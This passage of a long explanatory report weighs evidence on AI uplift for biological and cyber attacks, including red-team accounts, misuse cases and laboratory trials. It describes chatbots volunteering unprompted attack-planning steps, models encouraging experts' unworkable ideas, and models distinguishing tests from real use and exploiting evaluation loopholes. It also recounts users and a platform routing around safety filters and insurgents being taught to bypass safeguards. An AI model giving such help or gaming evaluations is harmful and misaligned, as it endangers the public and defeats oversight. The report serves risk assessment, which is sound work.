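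Machines may also do some of the physical work. Ben Mueller, writing alongside Donoughe, reports that a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA by following an AI-generated protocol. Few would-be attackers own such a robot, and assembling DNA is only one step. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* argues that developing weapons still requires repeated real-world testing, and that moving from design to physical work remains a serious obstacle. The 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage supports this view, at least for beginners using that year's models.

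### What red-teamers report

In April 2026, biosecurity experts who advise AI companies and stress-test their products described their chatbot conversations to the New York Times. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot had added steps to a hypothetical attack without prompting. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said, in remarks that SFist reprinted. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, received answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning, and other researchers confirmed his account. The company whose chatbot Relman tested later added safeguards, but he considered them insufficient.

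The companies replied that the answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. The first claim may be true without addressing Relman's concern. He already knew how to look things up, and he was disturbed at being told what he should have been looking for.

The claim about real-world harm is harder to dismiss, because these accounts have the usual limits of red-teaming. Nobody tried to carry out a plan or checked what the same person could have found without AI. An expert can also steer a conversation in ways a novice can't, so a chatbot that impresses Relman might give a beginner much less useful answers.

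### Small chances in a large population

Even if AI helps each beginner only slightly, the total effect may be large because there are so many beginners. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Transformer quotes. He worries that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", that there may be many of them, and that sooner or later one will kill millions.

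The argument is a multiplication. If a group contains *N* people, a share *q* of them would attempt an attack, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, then

expected successful attacks = *N* × *q* × *s*

The numbers below are invented. In this example, one person in 100,000 would attempt an attack, among both trained and untrained people. The untrained people are average members of the public, who are much less likely to succeed than the attacker in the earlier five-step example.

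| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100 million |
| People who would attempt an attack | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success without AI | 5% | 0.001% |
| Chance of success with AI | 10% | 0.02% |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.10 | 0.20 |

AI raises the trained person's chance of success by five percentage points and the untrained person's by about 0.02 points. The expected number of successful attacks rises fivefold, from 0.06 to 0.30, and the untrained group still accounts for nearly four-fifths of that increase.

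No practical trial could detect the change in the untrained group. With a thousand novices in each arm, there would be about an 80% chance that nobody in either arm succeeded. So a null result in a trial of a hundred or so people does not refute the population argument, and the argument's supporters cannot cite a trial that confirms it.

The calculation depends heavily on assuming that intent is equally common in both groups. Sceptics point out that the wish to kill is rare, and the wish to spend months growing a pathogen may be rarer still. Transformer describes the typical American mass shooter as a man in his thirties who acts alone, without special expertise or resources. Such a man may well not switch from guns to pathogens, even if he could learn how from a chatbot.

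If only 10 of the 1,000 untrained people would make the attempt, AI adds about 0.002 expected attacks through them and 0.05 through the one trained person, which reverses the conclusion. With these success rates, the untrained group matters more only if more than about 260 of its members would attempt an attack. Nobody knows the real number. AI could also raise it, since people who would once have dismissed an attack as hopeless might decide to try.

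### Why trained users may matter more

Other researchers who worry about current systems think the discussion has focused too much on novices. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely to benefit from AI. They already have most of what an attack requires, so help with the one thing they lack makes a bigger difference.

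In the earlier five-step chain, an attacker had a 5% chance of making the agent and a 6 in 10,000 chance of succeeding overall. A trained person whose chances on the same five steps are 95%, 70%, 40%, 60% and 30% has an overall chance of just under 5%. If AI doubles each person's chance of making the agent, it also doubles their overall chance. The first attacker's overall chance then rises by 6 in 10,000, while the trained person's rises by nearly 5 in 100, about eighty times as much.

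Trained users can also tell good advice from bad more often than beginners can, and they know what to ask. According to the Cambridge analysis, AI's usefulness similarly depends on an actor's existing capabilities and "absorptive capacity", meaning the ability to put new knowledge to use. Past cases give the argument some support. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and a graduate-trained virologist ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. If the argument is right, a model will help people with partial expertise well before it can help a complete beginner do the whole job, and trials on novices will detect the risk late.

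However, expertise does not fully protect people from a model's mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, biologists with doctorates who used its models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virological experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. According to Hindustan Times, every protocol written with the models still contained a critical error that would have made it fail. When the experts proposed something unworkable, the model often encouraged them and elaborated on the idea. Trained people are also few, and hardly any of them want to hurt anyone, so even a large gain for each would-be attacker might add little to the overall risk.

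### Scientists who evaded Anthropic's controls

The evidence of real use that became public in September 2026 is about people who already had scientific training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons.

In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work was gain-of-function research (genetic alteration that gives an organism a new or stronger property) on a mosquito-borne virus at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had built a system that sent refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned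 within days.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on avian influenza. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was mainly clerical. Anthropic's own safeguards were at issue, but its estimate fits what is known about those models.

Much of the work in the other three cases went through, although news reports described Anthropic as having blocked possible weapons work. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, for a reseller's customer. The last two cases involved toxins that also have medical uses. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop research of this kind.

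All this is good evidence that trained scientists want these models enough to evade controls, but much weaker evidence of what they intended. Anyone who wants to use Claude in a country where Anthropic does not sell it has to disguise their location, whatever the research is for. One researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in official progress reports, which is more suspicious, but Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Some of the scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive science.

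Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A company can see what its users ask and what the model writes, but not what happens in the laboratory afterwards, so none of these cases shows that AI helped anyone make a dangerous organism.

A case outside biology comes closer to showing an outcome. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guided rockets. The group's intent was plain, and the filters blocked many but not all of its requests. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were using Claude to troubleshoot the failure, as expected under the synthesis argument. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. In hacking, where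 AI agents can do much of the work themselves, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

In July 2026 the University of Cambridge published Antonia Juelich's study of AI use by Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria that has killed more than 35,000 people. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in 2025 and 2026. They told her that both of the group's factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, solve problems with weapons and design explosive devices. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the findings had led to calls for the United States and China to act on terrorist misuse of AI.

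Some former members said that foreign Islamic State operatives began introducing the tools in about 2023, supplying laptops and paid subscriptions and teaching commanders to get round the chatbots' safeguards. One described an AI unit of 23 people working from a solar-powered room. If these accounts are accurate, using a chatbot well was a skill most fighters lacked, but a few trainers could teach it to a roomful of people.

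Juelich's explanation of why the group valued chatbots is similar to SecureBio's. In an interview cited in NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*, she said fighters could describe the materials they had, ask follow-up questions when something went wrong, and get an answer suited to their situation instead of generic instructions.

Intent is clear here, unlike in the case of Anthropic's scientists, but the facts of the use are less certain. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence and that many of its central claims could not be independently verified. Former members of an armed group may exaggerate or misremember, although similar accounts from 27 of them are harder to dismiss than a single account.

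Juelich says her study cannot determine whether the chatbots made the group more dangerous. It records that former members believed AI had made them more effective. Boko Haram was building bombs long before ChatGPT existed, so the relevant comparison is with what its bomb-makers would have managed without a chatbot. To make that comparison, a researcher would need something like records of failed and successful devices from before and after the training, or from units with and without chatbot access, and nobody has published any.

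## The view that the evidence cannot yet rule serious uplift in or out

Some researchers think much of the evidence about current systems is as inconclusive as Juelich's study of Boko Haram. They do not think a model can be judged safe from weak trial results or dangerous from high test scores.

Luca Righetti made this case in an essay for METR in February 2026. Working with the research group Active Site, he had helped run the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage. He thinks the trial showed that the risk was lower than test scores had suggested, but he doesn't think it settled the question.

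### Why a high score is harder to interpret than a low one

Until recently, a company could test a new model on a biology benchmark, find that it did worse than experts, and take this as a fairly clear sign that the model added little risk. The inference was never conclusive, since a model can know less than a virologist and still know far more than a beginner.

According to Righetti, AI systems began to outperform experts on biology benchmarks in early 2025, and during that year many benchmarks stopped providing clear evidence against serious uplift. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, but a high score isn't clear evidence of serious uplift either, because benchmarks don't test whether a user can turn the model's answers into results.

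A trial can measure some of what a benchmark leaves out. Righetti reports that the 2025 trial's result surprised most of the biologists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it, and that several of them lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also showed how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. That baseline would make a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial easier to interpret. But the 2025 trial tested models from the middle of that year and covered only one threat model, a novice attempting standard laboratory tasks.

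### Trials take months and releases take weeks

Companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after its training ends. The trial's participants worked for eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. A company that held back a model until such a trial ended could fall well behind its competitors.

Preparation takes longer still. A team of four needed more than a year to design and pilot the laboratory tasks for the trial, get ethical approval and recruit 153 people. Righetti expects later trials to go faster, but somebody will still have to read hundreds of pages of conversations to find out where the models gave bad advice.

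The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between Righetti's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, which should make it much better value than a trial, but Righetti replies that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models could not match experts, and that models now beat most new benchmarks within months. He thinks the shortage of people who can organise a trial is a bigger obstacle than money, though he has an interest in that conclusion because he also uses the essay to recruit staff for Active Site.

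Other threat models will be harder to test. A trial of whether AI helps a team of experts design a new weapon would need participants who are scarce and busy, would have no established protocol against which to grade their work, and could itself be dangerous. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

### A trial every six months

Righetti accepts that companies can't run a trial before every release. He proposes running one about twice a year, with several models at a time, and relying on benchmarks in between. The trials would help show what a benchmark score means in practice.

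Suppose people using a model that scores 60% on a benchmark did no better in the laboratory than people without one. The developer of a model that scores 62% could then be fairly confident of a similar result, but the developer of one that scores 85% could only guess until the next trial. Comparing scores this way stops working as they approach 100%, because two models that both score close to 100% may differ greatly in what they let people do.

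Under the plan, some models will be in use for months before anyone tests them with human participants. If a company released a model just after a trial had begun, the next trial would start six months later and take about two months. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later, but this doesn't undo what users have already learned.

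The argument fails for irreversible releases. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall the copies or force anyone to install new safeguards. A trial that found serious uplift three months after release would come too late. Righetti also excludes cases where the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait is too long. In all these cases, the trial would have to come before the release, which brings back the delay his plan is meant to avoid.

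Because trials lag behind releases, Righetti wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. He thinks recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts early can test its filters on real traffic and make them refuse fewer legitimate scientific questions.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem from a government's perspective and calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive data.

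More testing may not resolve the dilemma. According to the report, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remain voluntary. The report makes no policy recommendations, including on how much evidence should be enough to act on.

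The claim that evidence "cannot rule out" serious uplift is also easy to misuse. No trial can exclude every possible gain, so someone could use the phrase to justify precautions against almost anything. The claim becomes informative when it specifies how large a gain would matter. A trial that excludes gains above 10 percentage points should reassure someone worried about a gain of 20 points, but not someone worried about a gain of two.

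### From a test score to an estimate of harm

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method intended to express this uncertainty in numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do without measuring the resulting risk. They want assessors to be able to say, for example, "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

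For misuse, the method divides risk into four factors:

expected annual harm = *A* × *T* × *P* × *D*

Here *A* is the number of attackers, *T* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware attacks on small companies.

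Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios. The team picked nine that were realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI. In the ransomware scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. It breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom that averages about $100,000.

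The team splits the chance of success into the steps of the attack, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but splitting an attack too finely leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgement.

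Estimates of the risk without AI come from incident reports, police and industry statistics, and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. A cybersecurity expert reviews each baseline. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

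An indicator is a measurement of the AI system that experts can use as evidence about the risk. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks as indicators: Cybench, which consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They consider uplift trials more comprehensive, but expensive and soon out of date. They also require that the best models still score well below a benchmark's maximum, so the method needs new benchmarks as models improve.

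**Mapping the indicator to uplift.** The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts imagined a model that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimated how each parameter would change if the criminals had it. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten parameters at five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons and revised their answers.

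To combine the experts' estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of expected annual losses. Comparing this distribution with the baseline gives the estimated uplift.

### What the ransomware estimate shows

The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks that the imagined model could solve, but the range was very wide. Murray and colleagues report an average increase that lies above the middle half of the simulated results. At least three-quarters of the results were therefore lower than the average, which a minority of very high ones pulled up.

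One expert can raise the average forecast far above what the rest of the group expects. If eight experts think AI will double the losses and a ninth thinks it will multiply them by 100, the average is about 13 times the baseline.

The answer also depends heavily on who makes the estimates. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts and estimate the same scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After all the estimates were multiplied together, the total increase based on human estimates could be more than ten times the simulated one.

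Simulated experts supplied all the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight scenarios, which makes those results more doubtful. AI as capable as the best models of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two, which were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down such attackers. But part of the reduction arose because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average even where they predicted little change.

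### False precision

One objection is that a dollar figure makes guesswork look like measurement. Errors also multiply. If each of the four factors could be up to three times as high, the total could be up to 81 times as high, and an official who sees only the average won't know how wide that range is. Murray and colleagues hold up aviation as a model, where US rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation engineers can check their estimates against long records of flights and component failures, but nobody has comparable records of AI misuse.

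Murray and colleagues concede much of this. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present and acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth. Their models leave out most of the ways defenders might respond and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They argue that publishing specific estimates is still useful because it lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which words like "significant" hide. In the ransomware scenario, the experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their discussion revealed why.

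| Factor | Why AI might raise it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Newcomers could use old ransomware code that is freely available | Established gangs demand deposits from new partners, and victims take known names more seriously |
| Attacks per group | AI could do the slow technical work | More attacks bring more risk of attention |
| Moving through the network | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
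| Getting the victim to pay | AI could find more valuable data and write more persuasive demands | Company policy and professional negotiators may matter more |

The list is useful even to someone who rejects every number, because each disagreement suggests something to investigate. For example, police records might show how often victims pay groups they have never heard of. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests negotiation, so the experts had little evidence for estimating its effect.

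Others can also see when a specific estimate turns out to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't move, Murray and colleagues would take that as strong evidence against the model. They predict that ransomware groups of this kind will each carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. Linking the increase to AI would still be difficult because AI capabilities and criminal activity are both changing quickly.

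## Whether knowledge of biology on tests becomes success in the laboratory

Murray and colleagues had to ask experts what a given test score would mean for an attacker. In biology, researchers have started to measure this by giving beginners a task and comparing those with AI to those with only the internet. Two such trials appeared in February 2026, both using the leading models of mid-2025. In one, participants answered questions and solved design problems at a computer, and AI more than tripled their accuracy. In the other, participants worked in a laboratory, and AI made so little difference that the researchers could not be sure it had helped.

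### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, using AI for one task and only the internet for the next. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long design or programming task, and the researchers randomly chose who could use AI for it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude, and compare their answers.

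The headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of answers that were right. If *p*₀ is the share of right answers without AI and *p*₁ the share with it, then

*OR* = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so "about three and a half times as accurate" would be a fairer description. The gain is large either way, but novices with AI still got about four-fifths of the answers wrong. The marking was strict, and many questions earned credit only if the participant picked every true statement and no false one.

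For four of the eight sets, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI. Novices with AI beat these experts on three of the four. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for novices with only the internet. The experts did better on the fourth, a test of molecular biology, scoring 33% to the novices' 25%. The comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the novices had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

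Models working alone often scored higher than novices who had their help. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult one. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The clearest exception to models doing better alone was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants had found some of those questions posted online.

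AI brought no gain on one set, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the published paper behind the problem, so nobody needed to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If they are right about the paper, much of the help on other tasks consisted of finding the right source. That would support Götting's view that public information is not the same as usable information. It would also suggest that AI adds less for someone who already has the key paper.

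Novices gained the most from AI on a DNA design task, scoring 78% with it and 17% without. The task came from a set that SecureBio built for AI agents. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models working alone matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical steps such as DNA design. Their results were more mixed where the work needed creativity, and they could not take over the whole process.

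Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering an important barrier to biological weapons, and they count tacit knowledge as part of that barrier. Their data can't support the claim about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study touched any equipment. They call it an urgent, open question whether the results carry over to a laboratory. One reason the results might not is that participants were overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without AI. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a test can ruin weeks of laboratory work.

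### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. The first group, of 77, could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

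Participants came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, which together stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, so participants had to work out a procedure and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

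The researchers' main measure, registered before the trial began, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, cloning and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded at all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI did slightly better on every individual task except cloning.

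| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.059) on a one-sided test for an advantage to the AI group, which is more lenient than a two-sided test. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. But dropping people after random assignment can reintroduce differences between the groups that the assignment had removed. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

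### How much uplift the trial leaves possible

With four successes in one group and five in the other, one participant's luck can change the comparison. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted another model to all five tasks combined after seeing the results. The model estimates each participant's ability and each task's difficulty. It lets the effect of AI vary between tasks but treats those effects as related, so evidence about growing cells also informs the estimate for producing a virus.

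On this analysis, AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. If 20% of novices can do a task with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with AI, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated multiplier is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the best guess for the success rate with AI is about 9%, with an upper limit of about 16%.

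An official could reasonably take these figures as a sign that the leading models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners can do, but not as evidence that the models had no effect. The estimate also depends more on the easier tasks, because most of the successes occurred there, and help with growing cells may be a poor guide to help with the harder work.

The laboratory results are still worth comparing with the computer trial, because the two studies used many of the same models. In the computer trial, AI multiplied accuracy by about three and a half. A gain that large lies outside the 95% interval for a typical laboratory task. The people and tasks were different, so the gap between the two numbers is not a measurement, but a forecast for the laboratory based on the computer results would have been too high.

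Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its own summary.) This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the sixth step has passed the five before it, so one early advantage can produce a lead at every later step. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

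AI therefore probably helped novices get started and get further. Whether that matters depends on the threat model. Participants could work only in the scheduled sessions, and the trial stopped after eight weeks. An attacker with more time might finish what a participant had begun, or might get stuck permanently at the same hard step.

A few novices may simply be good at laboratory work of this kind, with or without AI. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished the core tasks. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. These counts are tiny, so they are only weak evidence. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning also predicted who in the internet group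 would succeed at growing cells.

The only other public trial of this kind with a clear comparison group was much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had made no difference, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the success rates hard to interpret.

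The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In an earlier version, a chatbot that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Where the cloning attempts failed

Cloning was the only task in the larger trial on which the AI group did worse, and it depends the most on analysis at a computer. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use. The AI group sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

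*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), published in November by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, examined these failures more closely, using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank and a method that would join them. Both choices require reasoning, and a model with enough information should be able to get them right.

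By the original count, these choices seemed to have caused little trouble. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have had a good plan but failed in the laboratory work.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong pieces, and four more had the right pieces but a method that could not work. Twenty-nine people had used an approach that could have succeeded.

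| Outcome for the 77 people in the AI group | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong pieces of DNA | 4 | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | not separated | 4 |
| Failed at the bench | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The recount did not change the number of successes, but it changed the apparent cause of most of the failures. In the original count, 12 of 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%). In the recount, 12 of 29 did (41%). More people failed because they tried something that could not work (31) than because they could not carry out something that could have worked (17).

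Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%", which is 12 of the 29 people who chose well. They are right to be cautious, because those 29 were probably abler or more persistent than the 31 who chose badly, and some of the 31 would have failed even if they had chosen well. If all 31 had still failed, the rate would be 12 in 60, or 20%. If they had succeeded as often as the 29, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. The true rate is probably between 20% and 41%.

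It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to the models. A model can choose the right pieces only if the user supplies the relevant information, and a beginner may not know what is relevant. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed poorly on badly written prompts. An attacker's attempt fails either way, but the cause matters a good deal for predicting what happens next, because developers can improve the models and users can learn to ask better questions.

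The 41% also doesn't measure uplift, which would require the same figure for people without AI. People without AI had to choose pieces and a method too, and slightly more of them succeeded at the task as a whole. The recount does show that a low success rate is poor evidence of weak manual skill until someone has checked what the participants were trying to do.

### Whether newer models would change the result

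Better models might remove the obstacle of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had set participants back and handle poor prompts much better. The researchers expect that a future trial could show greater uplift.

This expectation is reasonable, but test results have misled people on the same point before. *LAB-Bench*, an earlier set of biology questions, includes a section on planning cloning experiments. According to *LABBench2* (2026), which presents its successor, models' scores on that section rose steadily until they passed the human level, although the human scores come with caveats. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because they did well on those questions, but the models then gave participants bad advice about cloning.

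*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a harder test in which models design complete cloning experiments, suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and produced an acceptable plan for 27.0% of the full design tasks. Lack of basic knowledge rarely caused the failures. Models tended to come close but make an error that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check, so experts still need to review their plans.

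With ten attempts at each of the 50 design tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced an acceptable plan for 36 of them. An expert who can recognise the good plan among the ten gains a lot from this. A novice may only be able to identify it by testing the plans in the laboratory, where each mistake wastes time and materials.

The two findings about 2026 models are compatible. Participants in the trial had to choose from a prepared set of materials, and Hong and colleagues say they simplified the cloning task compared with real work. A model may handle that choice well and still be unable to plan a whole experiment reliably. Anyone who expects much greater uplift from 2026 models should therefore say for which task. Repeating the trial might well show improvement in cloning, while a trial in which participants planned everything themselves might show less.

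Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study as the models improve. Until someone publishes such a trial, claims about how much today's models help with laboratory work rest on test questions and extrapolation from models more than a year old.

### Is tacit knowledge the barrier?

Some readers of the trial thought it confirmed that the need for tacit knowledge keeps beginners from doing dangerous biology. Others replied that the models at the time were not good enough. Both explanations can be tested against the data.

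AI helped most with growing cells, which takes clean technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. The only loss was in cloning, which depends heavily on choices made at a computer. These results look more like the reverse of what we would expect if tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, because AI should then have helped most with planning and least with manual work. Hong and colleagues found that participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but struggled to get correct answers about DNA.

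The internet group's results are equally hard to reconcile with the tacit account. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard for people who had never worked beside someone skilled in it, but more than half of the internet group learned to do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so participants seem to have learned things from watching the work that written instructions could not convey. This can fairly be read as showing the limits of text, but the videos are public too, and needing a skill offers limited protection against misuse if a beginner can learn it from videos in a few weeks.

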